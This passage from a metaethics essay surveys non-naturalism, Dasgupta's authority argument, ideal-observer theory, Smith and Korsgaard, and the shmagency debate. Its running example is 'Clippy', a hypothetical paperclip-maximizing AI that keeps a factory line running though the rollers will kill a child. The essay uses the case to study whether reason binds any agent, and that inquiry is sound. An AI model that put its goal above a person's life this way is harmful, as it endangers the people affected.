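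T. M. Scanlon states a similar view more exactly in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He takes the idea of a reason as basic and does not try to define it in terms of desire, rationality or anything else. He represents it as a four-place relation, R(p, x, c, a), which means that the fact p is a reason for the agent x, in circumstances c, to do a. In the factory, p is the fact that the rollers will kill the child, x is Clippy, c is the situation at the controls, and a is stopping the line. Scanlon insists that to say the relation holds is only to say that p justifies doing a. On his view, the fact that the rollers will kill the child justifies stopping the line without any extra ingredient.

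These philosophers disagree about how much their view adds to what exists. Parfit and Scanlon deny that irreducible normative truths require any strange objects. They think claims about reasons should be judged by the standards of reasoning about reasons, much as claims about numbers are judged by the standards of mathematics. Enoch thinks realists should admit that their view is a heavy commitment and then defend it.

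### Enoch's argument from deliberation

An old objection to irreducible normative facts is that we don't need them to explain anything we observe. Physicists need electrons to explain what happens in their instruments, but we can explain the bystander's horror through biology and psychology without mentioning wrongness. If we should believe only in what our best explanations need, there seems to be no reason to believe in wrongness.

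Enoch, who is also known for an objection to deriving norms from the nature of agency, accepts that irreducibly normative truths are not indispensable to explanation. In his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), he argues that they are indispensable to deliberation instead, and that this is an equally respectable ground for belief. He restated the argument in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* and developed it in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Alex Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out its steps, which in simpler words are these:

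1. If something is indispensable to a project that is itself indispensable, we are justified in believing that the thing exists.
2. Deliberation is an indispensable project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

"Indispensable" has two senses here. A project is indispensable if we cannot, or rationally should not, opt out of it. Deciding what to do is such a project, unlike golf, which we can opt out of. A thing is indispensable to a project if doing without it would destroy or greatly weaken our reason for taking up the project.

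The claim that deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths rests on what deliberating is like. Enoch's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. Unlike someone picking one of a dozen identical cereal boxes, she is trying to make the right choice, and it feels to her as though there is an answer that she did not create. Telling her to consult her desires would not help. She may want to be a lawyer, but as Enoch puts it, when we deliberate "we know our desires are merely our desires", and she wants to know whether hers are worth acting on.

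Enoch supports the link between indispensability and justified belief with a general principle. He thinks that if we cannot opt out of a project, and only one method of forming beliefs gives us a chance of succeeding at it, we are justified in using that method even without independent proof that it works. This would explain why we may trust our senses, which we cannot check without using them. It would also explain why scientists may believe in whatever their best explanations require.

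Worsnip grants this principle for the sake of argument but denies that Enoch's conclusion follows from it. The principle is about methods. Scientists who infer that electrons exist because the best explanation includes them use a method that explanation requires. The matching method for deliberation would be to infer that something exists because deliberation presupposes it. But nobody reasons this way when deciding between law and philosophy. People reason this way, if at all, when they do metaethics, which they can easily give up. So even if deliberation does presuppose normative truths, Enoch's principle does not justify inferring that there are any.

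James Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, attacks the claim that deliberation needs irreducible truths. He imagines people who "schmeliberate". They try to meet the standards set by their deepest concerns, such as love, security, justice and country air, and take no interest in whether irreducible facts support those concerns. His character Albert turns on the radio to hear Bach's Mass in B minor because he loves it, has the hour free, and values that sort of enjoyment. Albert can examine any of his desires in light of the others, and he can make mistakes and regret them. Lenman says that schmeliberating feels exactly like deliberating. If so, the feeling of looking for a right answer is not evidence of irreducible truths.

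Enoch had seen that the more he builds into the idea of deliberation, the more plausible it is that deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths, but the less plausible it is that nobody can opt out of it. Lenman thinks Enoch never finds an idea of deliberation that makes both claims plausible. He asks us to imagine that Enoch's critics persuade him that there are no such truths. Enoch would still have to decide what to do the next morning, and he would still care about most of the same things.

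*In Defense of Deliberative Indispensability* (Lutz 2021) says that existing criticisms of the argument miss its core and that it is much stronger than its critics allege. Mikayla Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, proposes a version based on inquiry. She argues that creatures like us need to believe in irreducible normative facts to inquire successfully, and that this need justifies the belief.

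But even a successful version of the argument would not show that Clippy is wrong about what matters. Clippy also makes decisions, such as which wire supplier to use, and it can choose badly. If Lenman is right, Clippy gets by with schmeliberation and doesn't need irreducible truths. If Enoch is right, Clippy's decisions commit it to such truths as much as ours do, but the argument does not establish what those truths are, so Clippy could go on deliberating in the belief that paperclips are what matters. To show that this belief is wrong, we would have to rely on our conviction that the child's life matters more.

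### Why Clippy is wrong, whatever it wants

Most non-naturalists rely on that conviction, and they think we are entitled to it. If they are right, Clippy is wrong to keep the line running, and would be wrong even if paperclips were all that anyone had ever wanted. In Enoch's words, normative truths do not "constitutively depend on our responses or attitudes or desires". They may still be about desires or feelings. For example, happiness may be the only thing worth pursuing for its own sake, but if so, that truth does not depend on what Clippy or anyone else wants.

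This goes further than Yudkowsky's view that Clippy and the bystander are concerned with different subjects. A non-naturalist can say that there is one subject, what there is reason to do, and that Clippy's conduct is wrong by the only standard that bears on it. On this view, if Clippy said that it ought to keep the line running, it would be saying something false. Its engineering could be faultless even if it had missed the fact that the child's death counts against what it is doing. It could also know that fact and ignore it. Chappell says that an agent who judges something good and is not moved by it at all is failing to respond to what it takes to be reasons.

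Many people who ask whether doing right is *really* better seem to want an answer like this. It also meets the physics form of the objection, because non-naturalists never expected physics to list every fact. It leaves open whether an irreducible fact about rightness could give Clippy, or anyone else, a reason to follow one ordering over another.

### Spiral nebulae and waterspouts

P. H. Nowell-Smith doubted it in his book *Ethics* (1954). He compared the non-naturalist to an explorer who has found a new world, mapped it, and described what is in it. For a curious person, he wrote, learning about values or duties in this way might be as exciting as "learning about spiral nebulae or waterspouts", but astronomers who discover a nebula do not expect people to change how they live because of it.

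Korsgaard raised the same worry in her 1981 doctoral dissertation, in a passage that Chappell quotes. She asked why we should govern our lives for the sake of things with a property about which we can say very little, and thought a commitment to happiness or pleasure would at least be easier to understand. Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton later remarked that the open question argument could be used against the people who first used it. If knowing that an act is pleasant leaves you wondering whether to do it, knowing that it has a simple non-natural property seems likely to leave you wondering too.

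The worry is that non-naturalists have only added more facts to the "is" side of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a similar point about realism in general in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. He contrasts ethics with science and argues that if a conclusion about what we ought to do is just one more fact, it does not settle what to do.

As Hayward observes, Nowell-Smith and the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta challenge non-naturalism on normative grounds. They are willing to suppose that non-natural facts exist, and they ask why we should be guided by them. The usual objection is instead that such facts are too strange to believe in.

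### Dasgupta's argument about authority

Dasgupta made the complaint into a careful argument in *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority* (2017). He grants, for the sake of argument, that there is a property of the sort that non-naturalists believe in, and he calls it P. Non-naturalists say that P is goodness. Dasgupta asks why anyone should promote it. His argument comes down to three premises:

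- If P is goodness, then P has authority over us, so that we ought to promote it.
- If P has authority over us, something explains why it does.
- If P is irreducible in the way that non-naturalists say, nothing explains why it has authority over us.

It follows that P is not goodness. The universe might still contain P, and P might even belong to exactly those outcomes that kind people try to bring about. But P would be one more curiosity, like the nebula, and non-naturalists would be wrong to say they had found what makes it true that some outcomes are better than others.

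Few people would deny that we ought to promote goodness, at least other things being equal. Whether this needs an explanation is more open to dispute, but there is some reason to ask for one. Things have countless properties, such as being heavy, older than the Moon, or made in Belgium, that nobody thinks we ought to promote for their own sake. If P is an exception, it is natural to ask why.

Dasgupta asks non-naturalists to play fair when they name their property, which means that they may not give it a name that takes its authority for granted. This rules out the obvious reply that P is goodness and that of course we ought to promote goodness. Someone who holds that water is mercury, for example, faces the objection that people can drink water but mercury poisons them. He would be cheating if he answered that mercury must be safe to drink because it is water and water is safe to drink.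 He has to show that mercury does what water does before he can call it water. Likewise, a non-naturalist has to show that P has authority before calling it goodness and applying to it everything we already believe about goodness.

Under this rule, there seem to be two places to look for an explanation. One is the other properties of things that have P. Suppose that everything with P also makes people happy, and that we ought to make people happy. We would then have some reason to look for things with P, as someone looking for a fire has reason to look for smoke. But P would matter only as a sign of happiness. This explanation also derives P's authority from that of happiness, which it assumes.

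The other possible explanation is P's essence, or what it is to be P. A triangle has three sides because that is what a triangle is, and no further reason is needed. Perhaps it is likewise part of what P is that we ought to promote it. Dasgupta rejects this explanation too, because the same rule about names applies to the word "ought". A non-naturalist will presumably say that what we ought to do is itself an irreducible matter. If we give it the neutral name Q, the proposal is that P, by its nature, comes with Q. That may be true, but someone who wondered why P should guide her choices can wonder the same about Q, and the connection between them gives her no reason to act on either.

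The argument does not show that non-naturalists are worse off than everyone else, because a philosopher who says that goodness is pleasure must also explain why we ought to promote pleasure. But non-naturalists often defend their view by arguing that only irreducible facts could capture morality's authority. If they cannot explain that authority either, they lose much of this advantage.

### Chappell's reply

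*A critique of Dasgupta's normative argument against moral non-naturalism* contends that the argument rests on a mistaken assumption. One candidate is the idea that non-naturalists want us to care about non-natural properties. Chappell finds this idea in the complaints of Korsgaard and Nowell-Smith, and his answer to them also applies to Dasgupta.

He agrees that it would be odd to care about a non-natural property. A list of what matters in life might include love, happiness and success in your most important projects, but you would not add "goodness" as a further item, let alone "property P". The bystander should want to stop the line for the child's sake. If she only wanted to do whatever is right, and would have been just as happy to stack paperclips had that been right, she would be treating the child as a means to a clean record. Chappell, following the philosophers Michael Smith and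 Nomy Arpaly, calls this a kind of fetishism.

On Chappell's account, non-natural properties mark which natural features matter, and how. The child's life is what we ought to protect, and its normative property is that of being something we ought to protect. Korsgaard asked why we should live for the sake of things with a non-natural property. Chappell answers that these things are love, happiness and the like, and that there is nothing mysterious about living for their sake.

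Chappell allows some exceptions. Suppose you know everything about the minds of chickens, including how weakly one moment of a chicken's life is connected with the next, and you still can't decide whether it is wrong to kill a happy chicken painlessly. You want to avoid doing harm, so you want to know whether such a weak connection is enough to give the chicken a stake in its own survival. Here you do care about an abstract normative question. Chappell thinks this makes perfect sense, partly because the question is whether chickens are like other creatures you already care about.

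This part of the reply is persuasive about motivation, but Dasgupta could accept it and rephrase his question. If P marks the child's life as something to protect, why should we be guided by P, when some other property might mark paperclips, or even helium, in the same way? Chappell answers that the question rests on a mistaken view of what non-naturalists believe. They think goodness is purely normative, and that we cannot even think about it directly without thinking of it as normative. Anyone could sensibly doubt their view if it started with a property that had some other nature, such as a spooky glow, and then proposed that the glow was also goodness.

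Chappell therefore considers a letter such as "P" misleading, because it suggests that we could identify the property in some other way. Without the letter, the doubt becomes "I see that this has the property of being good, but is it good?", and the answer is trivially yes. A person can refer to goodness indirectly, for example as the property that Moore wrote so much about, and not see from that description why it matters. But that is because she has grasped only a fact about Moore's writings and does not yet understand goodness itself.

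Dasgupta replies that "P" is only a variable. A mathematician who says "let n be an even number" is labeling a number of the kind under discussion so that she can reason about it, without claiming to know it by its appearance or any other description. Dasgupta does the same with the property that non-naturalists believe in. He needs to suppose only that there is such a property, as non-naturalists themselves insist, and can then ask why it has authority. He does not need to suppose that it has a hidden nature or that anyone can think about it in non-normative terms.

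The rejoinder shows that the label is harmless, but it is less clear that it shows the question is a good one. When the theorist identified water with mercury, we could examine mercury under its own name, find out what it does to people who drink it, and see that it fails the test. If Chappell is right, we can't examine goodness in a comparable way, because whatever we learn about the property, we learn by thinking about what is good. A non-naturalist can complain that no irreducibly normative property could pass Dasgupta's test, however much authority it had.

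A critic will see the same situation as a fault in the theory. Chappell's account describes how we *think* about goodness. We may well be unable to think of something as good while leaving open whether it is good in that sense, but it would not follow that the world contains a property that deserves to be thought of in this way. Matti Eklund's work on alternative normative concepts begins from a related worry. Clippy's people might have a concept that applies to paperclips and that they can use only approvingly. Their question "it's good, but is it good?" would then seem trivial to them too.

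### Ethical idlers

Jackson, who developed moral functionalism, also objects that non-natural properties would be superfluous. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) he imagines someone who sees that an action will kill many people and save no one, but says that this is not enough to rule the action out. The person says that what really matters is an extra property of the action that only ethical terms can pick out. Jackson finds this absurd. If the deaths are enough to rule the action out, the extra properties add nothing, and he calls them ethical "idlers".

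Gibbard describes the same thing from the point of view of someone about to help others. This person decides to help because of what it will do for them, despite the burdens. Once he has seen the benefits and burdens, does he also need to see which of his possible acts is "exnat", Gibbard's word for having a non-natural property?

Chappell answers that non-naturalists never meant the extra property to justify refusing to act. The deaths justify refusing, and the property accounts for the fact that they do. When we say that killing many people and saving none is something to avoid, or that saving many and harming none is something to pursue, we attribute something to each of them, and non-naturalists think that what we attribute is irreducible.

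The reply depends on separating two questions that have the same wording. Someone who asks "Why is it wrong to cause pain for fun?" usually wants to know what makes the act wrong. The answer is that it hurts, and a non-naturalist gives this answer as readily as anyone. Less often, the person wants to know what an act's wrongness consists in. Chappell answers that it consists in the act's having the property of being wrong. He admits that this is not very informative, but he thinks it is true and does not compete with the answer about pain.

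This is a good defence against the charge that a non-naturalist would have to care about the wrong thing. But it shows only that a normative property explains something, not that the property must be irreducible. The property that fills the role of rightness in Jackson's own theory could also account for the difference between killing and saving. To show that it could not, Chappell needs Parfit's claim that normative facts differ in kind from natural ones.

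Matt Bedke challenges the same point in a different way in *A Menagerie of Duties?* (2014). If our moral judgements were beliefs about non-natural properties, we should expect them to change with our evidence about those properties, as a belief about the weather changes when we look out of the window. Bedke argues that they do not, because people who became convinced that no non-natural properties exist would not tend to stop judging that cruelty is wrong. He concludes that moral judgements are not beliefs about non-natural properties, though they may still be beliefs and such properties may exist.

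Chappell imagines a trustworthy oracle telling us that pain has no non-natural properties. He says we should then give up non-naturalism but still believe that pain is bad. In the same way, he says, if people who think consciousness is non-physical learned that everything is physical, they should change their theory rather than conclude that nobody is conscious. This position is consistent, since we can be surer that pain is bad than we are of any theory about badness. But it means that we could stop believing in non-natural facts and keep the moral judgement, so a person who had relied on those facts for her reason to care about pain would find that she had never needed them.

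### Authority without an explanation

A non-naturalist can still reject Dasgupta's demand for an explanation and say that goodness has authority and nothing explains why. Chappell describes the basic normative truths as brute and normative properties as bedrock. H. A. Prichard argued similarly in 1912 that the question "Why should I do what I ought to do?" is confused, because any answer either repeats that you ought to do it or changes the subject, for example to whether it will benefit you. Every theory leaves something unexplained, and physicists do not reject a fundamental law just because they cannot derive it from a deeper one.

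Dasgupta's argument does not refute this position, because the position denies one of his premises. But it does not help the bystander in the factory convince Clippy to stop the line. When she says that it ought to, Clippy asks why, and she answers that the rollers will kill the child, which Clippy already knew. Clippy asks why that should count for more than a million paperclips, and she says that it just does. If Clippy believed that paperclips had irreducible importance, it could answer her questions in the same way. A non-naturalist thinks that the bystander's answers are true and Clippy's are false, but neither of them could say anything that would show this to the other.

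Anyone who gives this answer has to accept other unexplained facts as well. Normative facts are supposed to be different in kind from natural facts, yet any two possible worlds with the same natural facts must also have the same normative facts. Our moral beliefs also have to match the normative facts somehow. Enoch thinks that evolution shaped those beliefs by selecting for something like survival, and that survival, or something closely connected with it, happens to be good. Its goodness played no part in the selection, since he does not think that normative facts cause anything. Lenman calls this a happy cosmic coincidence and finds it incredible. Enoch concedes that it is still somewhat miraculous.

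In return, non-naturalists can say that Clippy is mistaken, not just different, which Yudkowsky cannot say. How much that is worth depends on what people want from moral facts. In *Oh, all the wrongs I could have performed!*, Enoch and Weinshtock Saadon (2023) ask why anyone should care about morality if this kind of realism is true. Their abstract on PhilArchive describes someone who grows up as an Orthodox Jew, decides that the religion is a mistake, and regrets all the shrimp he could have eaten. His regret makes sense, but it would not make sense for someone who stopped believing in moral realism to regret all the fun he could have had hurting people's feelings.

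The example fits Chappell's view that we should care about people, not non-natural properties. It also suggests that the authority people feel in morality does not come from their belief in such properties. The bystander would try to stop the line whether or not she believed in irreducible moral facts, and Clippy would keep it running even if it knew that doing so was wrong as a matter of irreducible fact.

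## The answer that reason or agency imposes the ordering

An irreducible fact about rightness could leave Clippy unmoved, so some philosophers try to ground the ranking in reasoning and acting, which Clippy already does. If reasoning and acting commit anyone who does them to putting the child's life above the paperclips, then Clippy is being inconsistent, and the bystander could point this out without appealing to any fact that Clippy is free to ignore.

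### Firth's ideal observer

People often dismiss a moral judgement because of some defect in the person who made it. The judge did not know all the facts, or was the defendant's brother, or was in a rage. Firth (1952), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, built a definition of moral words on this habit. He imagined an observer with none of these defects and proposed that to call an act right is to say that any such observer would approve of it. An encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, lists six traits:

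- The observer is omniscient about non-moral facts.
- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can vividly imagine everything it knows, including what the rollers would feel like to the child.
- It is disinterested, so it does not favour any particular person.
- It is dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy, hatred or love toward anyone in particular.
- It is consistent.
- In all other respects it is normal.

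Such an observer doesn't have to exist, just as sugar doesn't have to touch water to be soluble. The observer's approval makes an act right, rather than detecting that it was right already. Firth therefore limits the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts, because the definition would be circular if the observer also knew which acts were right.

The definition does not mention the speaker or the speaker's society, so two people who argue about an act make conflicting claims about the same observer. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this ground, because many theories that tie moral truth to someone's state of mind cannot easily explain how moral communities can really disagree.

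Clippy has most of the six traits or could acquire them. It could know every non-moral fact, picture the child's pain exactly and treat like cases alike. It bears the child no grudge. It is arguably even disinterested, because it does not care whose paperclips they are. If Clippy counted as an ideal observer, then not every ideal observer would approve of stopping the line. Only the sixth trait clearly rules Clippy out, because "normal" here means normal for a human being. Firth's theory ranks the child first, but the ranking seems to come more from ordinary human responses than from knowledge or impartiality. Clippy can agree that a calm and well-informed human would want the line stopped, and still ask why it should care.

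### Smith's appeal to convergence

Michael Smith tried to explain reasons for action without appealing to a normal human being. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes making your desires more coherent by looking for general desires that make sense of the particular ones and dropping those that don't fit.

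Your fully rational self is an adviser, not a model to copy. Smith uses the example of losing a squash match and being so angry that you want to hit your opponent with your racquet. If you were fully rational, you would calmly walk over and shake hands. But as things are, you would hit him if you got close enough, so your fully rational self would want you to leave the court.

Smith uses this analysis to explain how a moral judgement can be a belief and still move people to act. If you believe you would want to keep your promise if you were fully rational, but you have no desire to keep it, your belief and your desires fit together badly. A rational person will tend to remove the mismatch by acquiring the desire, though someone who is depressed or weak-willed may not.

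So far, each person's reasons could depend on what she happened to want at the start. Smith thinks this gets the idea of a reason wrong. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to stop the line, they take themselves to be arguing about one question, not comparing their psychologies. He therefore says there is such a reason only if *all* fully rational agents would converge on wanting the line stopped in those circumstances.

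Smith accepts that there are no reasons of this kind unless rational agents would converge, but his analysis doesn't show that they would. He is optimistic because people who argue about morality often do reach agreement, as they eventually did about slavery, and he blames many of the remaining disputes on people who refuse to question their traditions. But the people in these arguments were all human beings, who start with similar needs and feelings. Their agreement is weak evidence about whether agents that start with different ones would converge with us.

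Clippy's desires are already about as coherent as desires can be. It wants more wire, a faster line and a bigger factory, and one general desire explains all of these. Smith discusses a somewhat similar human case, a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to enrich himself however much it harms other people. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance for sticking to his opinion about reasons when nearly everyone disagrees. The charge might unsettle a criminal who claims to know what any rational person would want, but Clippy doesn't have to claim this. It can say that it has no opinion about reasons in Smith's sense and continue making paperclips.

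If even one fully rational agent would go on wanting paperclips, rational agents do not converge, and on Smith's analysis the bystander has no reason to save the child either. It is odd for her reason to save a child to depend on what Clippy would want after reflection.

### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for a reason is already committed to valuing humanity. She does not try to predict what rational agents would end up wanting. According to *Alienation and the Metaphysics of Normativity* (Samuel 2023), she thinks realists treat normative facts as objects we happen to have noticed, and so cannot explain what those facts have to do with us. She starts instead with a person who has to decide what to do.

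In *The Sources of Normativity* this person is a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could destroy it in secret. She would disapprove of herself for it, but she has read Hume and believes people have this feeling because such acts usually do harm, which this one would not. She asks whether the feeling is really a reason and decides it is not. She is now inclined to do whatever is most useful, but this is another inclination, and she can ask the same question about it.

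Korsgaard's answer to the lawyer's problem also provides her argument for morality. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, divides it into three phases, which run from free choice to a law, from the law to the value of your own humanity, and from there to the value of everyone's. In smaller steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. You can step back from any impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks that other animals cannot do this, so their desires settle what they do.
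2. You cannot act until you endorse some impulse as a reason. That takes a principle, and because your will is free, you have to adopt the principle yourself.
3. You decide what to endorse by relying on a practical identity, a description under which you value yourself, such as being a mother or a doctor.
4. You could give up any particular identity of this kind, but you need some identity in order to have reasons at all. You have this need because you are human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective creature that needs reasons. In taking any of your identities seriously, you therefore treat your humanity as important.
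5. So if you act for reasons, you must value your own humanity.
6. Reasons are public and cannot belong to one person alone. If your humanity is a source of reasons for you, it is a source of reasons for others, and theirs is for you.
7. So if you act for reasons, you must value everyone's humanity, and this rules out treating people in the ways that morality forbids.

Korsgaard needs the later steps because the principle in step 2 does not have to be moral. An egoist who always promotes her own interests also follows a principle.

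A critic could accept step 5 but reply that we might all be forced to think ourselves valuable and still be mistaken. The philosopher Barry Stroud made a well-known objection of this form to arguments about knowledge, saying that they may show what we have to believe without showing that it is true. Korsgaard answers that value, like colour, is accessible only from the inside. If you opened someone's skull, you would not find the colours that person sees, and if you describe human beings from the outside, you can report only that they find themselves valuable. She tells anyone who thinks values are unreal to go and make a choice. She later restated the idea in *Valuing Our Humanity*, writing that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, we express a value we necessarily place on ourselves.

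Stern concludes, rather to his surprise, that one form of the argument up to step 5 can be made to work if we grant its assumptions. These include Korsgaard's view of value and her arguments against realism, which he has criticized elsewhere.

### From one's own humanity to everyone's

Critics have objected most to step 6. Korsgaard supports it with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a private language, one that only its speaker could understand, is impossible. If nobody else could check whether I was using a word correctly, there would be no difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to, and the word would mean nothing. Korsgaard thinks that private reasons are impossible too, and an egoist's reasons would be private because he says that his interests give reasons only to him.

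Stern reports the objection that John Skorupski and Thomas Nagel made to this. An egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense, because other people can understand them. Suppose two runners both want to win a race. Each knows that the other has a reason to run fast, and can judge whether the other's tactics serve that reason. It does not follow that either has a reason to help the other win. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative, because it counts for one person and not for everyone. Wittgenstein's argument does not show that there are no agent-relative reasons.

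If step 6 fails, the argument shows at most that each of us must value ourselves, which an egoist can accept. Even if it succeeds, the way it brings in other people may seem strange. Samuel observes that theories which start from the agent bring other people in only indirectly, for example because the agent has accepted a universal principle. The bystander wants to stop the line because of what the rollers will do to the child, but on Korsgaard's theory, the full explanation of why the child matters to the bystander begins with the bystander's need for reasons of her own. Samuel thinks that theories which start from other people struggle instead to explain why facts about others should matter to the agent.

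### What agency demands of Clippy

Korsgaard's argument applies to Clippy only if Clippy asks whether its drive toward paperclips is a reason. If it never does, it resembles the animals in step 1, however good it is at engineering. It would not be an agent in her sense, and the argument would not show that it has any obligations. The bystander could stop it, as she might stop a runaway machine, but she could not accuse it of contradicting itself.

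Suppose that Clippy does reflect. It asks whether its impulse to keep the production line running gives it a reason to act, and decides that it does, because Clippy is a maker of paperclips. Being a maker of paperclips looks like a practical identity. Korsgaard would say that Clippy needs some identity because it is a reflective being, and must therefore value its own reflective nature (Clippy's equivalent of humanity). But Clippy may value its ability to reflect only because it helps to make paperclips. In that case, Clippy would melt itself down for wire if that produced more of them.

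Korsgaard could reply that paperclips are worth pursuing only because Clippy has chosen to pursue them, so Clippy has to value itself as the chooser before it can value what it chooses. Clippy might reject this and say that paperclips are valuable in themselves. Skorupski similarly asks whether there might still be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. To rule this out, Korsgaard has to rely on her case against realism. Even if Clippy did come to value its own reflective nature, it would still need step 6 to get from there to valuing the child.

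Korsgaard's view is a form of constitutivism, on which some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Enoch explains the appeal of this idea in *Shmagency Revisited* (in Brady, 2011, *New Waves in Metaethics*). If a builder asks why a house should keep out the weather, we can tell him that someone who isn't trying to make a shelter isn't building a house. Constitutivists hope to give an equally short answer to someone who asks why she should be moral. They also hope to reconcile the belief that your reasons depend on your motives with the belief that some reasons apply to everyone. If every agent must have certain motives, every agent will have the reasons that go with them.

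David Velleman, whose main statement of the view is *How We Get Along* (2009), holds that all agents share one motive, a desire to understand themselves. People want what they do to make sense to them, which may be why someone who walks into a room and forgets what she came for tends to stop. Clippy qualifies as an agent more easily on this theory than on Korsgaard's. But keeping the line running makes perfect sense to Clippy, and it would be baffled by the idea of stopping a profitable line for the sake of a child. So if agents should do what makes sense to them, Clippy should keep the line running. Velleman is much less confident than Korsgaard that morality follows from the nature of agency.

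### Agents and shmagents

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argued that constitutivism would fail even if its defenders were right about what agency involves. Suppose Korsgaard convinces Clippy that nothing counts as an action unless the one who does it values humanity. Clippy can reply that it is then a "shmagent" and performs "shmactions", which are as much like actions as anything can be without that commitment. It can still make paperclips, so it can ask why it should want to be an agent.

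Enoch compares agency to chess. Someone arranging the pieces because they look pretty can ignore the rules. To show that he ought to follow them, you would first have to show that he has a reason to play chess. Likewise, the constitutive norms of agency bind Clippy only if it has a reason to be an agent. That reason could not come from those norms, so constitutivism would leave out the normative fact on which their authority depends.

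Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from a game like chess in two ways. By agency he means the capacity to shape what you do in response to reasons, and to ask for and give reasons. First, agency has the largest jurisdiction, because anyone who plays chess, builds a house or decides to give up either is also exercising agency. Second, it has what Ferrero calls closure. You can step outside chess to ask whether to play it, but asking whether to be an agent is asking for a reason, which is itself something agents do.

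A shmagent who argues with Korsgaard is therefore already an agent. There may be creatures truly indifferent to reasons, but they do not raise objections. Ferrero says that if one of them happened to make the sounds "why should I be an agent?", it would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot that had learned the words. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or killing themselves, but someone considering suicide is weighing reasons, and so is still an agent.

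Enoch anticipated part of this reply and suggested that someone might take part in agency under protest, without accepting its aims. Ferrero answers that a person forced to play chess at gunpoint may only be pretending to play, but nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself something an agent does on purpose.

Velleman makes a similar point about the question "Why should I care about making sense to myself?" Anyone who asks it is looking for a reason, and so already wants her conduct to make sense. The question has an answer from inside agency, which is that it makes sense to try to make sense. If she means to ask it from outside every framework, Velleman thinks she has not yet asked anything, just as "How can I play well?" has no answer until you say which game you mean.

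### Enoch's answer

In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch grants that human beings can't help being agents, but he points out that neither "you do care" nor "you can't help caring" answers "should I care?" He describes himself as a grudging patriot. He believes that patriotism is morally unjustified, yet the flag and the national anthem move him, and he cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He has tried to stop and can't, but being unable to stop doesn't justify patriotism.

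He also thinks it is a mistake to treat the shmagent as an opponent who loses if her position is unstable. A philosopher might argue in a paper that philosophers should write only books, because papers make them superficial. She may look foolish, but people who write papers still have to answer her arguments. Likewise, agents can raise the question about their own agency, and it would remain even if no shmagent had ever existed.

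Velleman's remaining claim is that the question "Why should I care about self-understanding?" is incomplete. Enoch replies that it seems fine as it stands, unlike "The Empire State Building is taller," which obviously needs something more. He allows that a theory might explain so much that we should anyway accept its implication that the question is incomplete. But he says that a rival theory could combine Velleman's account of agency with one irreducible reason to care about self-understanding. That theory would explain just as much, and the question would make sense.

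Enoch concludes that the dispute comes down to whether this outside question makes sense. The question resembles Yudkowsky's regress about what is *really* better, where every attempt to rank the standards used another standard. Enoch believes in irreducible reasons, so he has something for the question to be about, but philosophers who don't believe in them will find it easier to believe that the question is empty. The debate over shmagents probably can't settle this.

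Enoch notices that a constitutivist could say that to have a reason simply *is* to stand in the right relation to the aim of agency. Agents would then not need a separate reason to be agents. He thinks no constitutivist has yet developed this defence. It resembles the reductions that Moore attacked, and whoever proposes it will have to show that having a reason does amount to standing in that relation. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's constitutive norm comes from.

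### Which norms survive

Even if Ferrero is right that nobody can argue from outside agency, he has not shown that agency requires much. He says he is defending the strategy, not deriving particular norms. He also doesn't claim that agents will necessarily find a reason to be agents. If an agent discovered a conclusive reason not to be one, she would immediately have to stop responding to reasons, including that one. Ferrero takes this paradox as further evidence of how unusual agency is.

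Constitutivists also face a trade-off that Enoch describes. The more they build into the idea of agency, the more norms they can derive from it, but the less plausible it is that every agent must satisfy it. Clippy, for example, chooses between options, responds to what it treats as reasons, and can explain its choices. If we said that it isn't an agent because it doesn't value humanity, we would be putting morality into the definition of agency. But if we accept that it is an agent, we can't expect to derive concern for the child from agency alone.

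Agency does seem to impose two norms, taking the necessary means to your ends and keeping your beliefs and intentions consistent. Suppose Clippy said it wanted paperclips above all else, knew it needed wire, and could easily order some, but never did. After a while we would doubt that it had the goal at all. An agent can break either norm now and then, but a being that ignored them entirely would hardly be pursuing anything.

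These norms also withstand the shmagency objection better than morality does. Enoch would insist that we can still ask why anyone should be consistent, but Clippy can accept the answer that inconsistent plans produce fewer paperclips. This does not prove that the norms have authority of their own, since the answer appeals to what Clippy already wants and assumes that Clippy cares about means to its ends. Still, Clippy has some motive to follow the norms, and it has no comparable motive to value the child.

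Neither norm ranks the child's life above the paperclips. They limit how Clippy may pursue its goal but don't change the goal, so a Clippy that obeyed both perfectly would keep the production line running and waste less wire.

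## The answer that the ordering comes from what agents care about

If reason limits only how an agent pursues its goals, the goals have to come from somewhere else. Philosophers in Hume's tradition think that an agent's goals and reasons both come from what it already cares about. On their view, the bystander has strong reason to save the child and Clippy has none, even if both are fully informed and perfectly consistent. They also think there is no standpoint independent of what the two care about from which one of them is right.

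### Williams and the bottle of petrol

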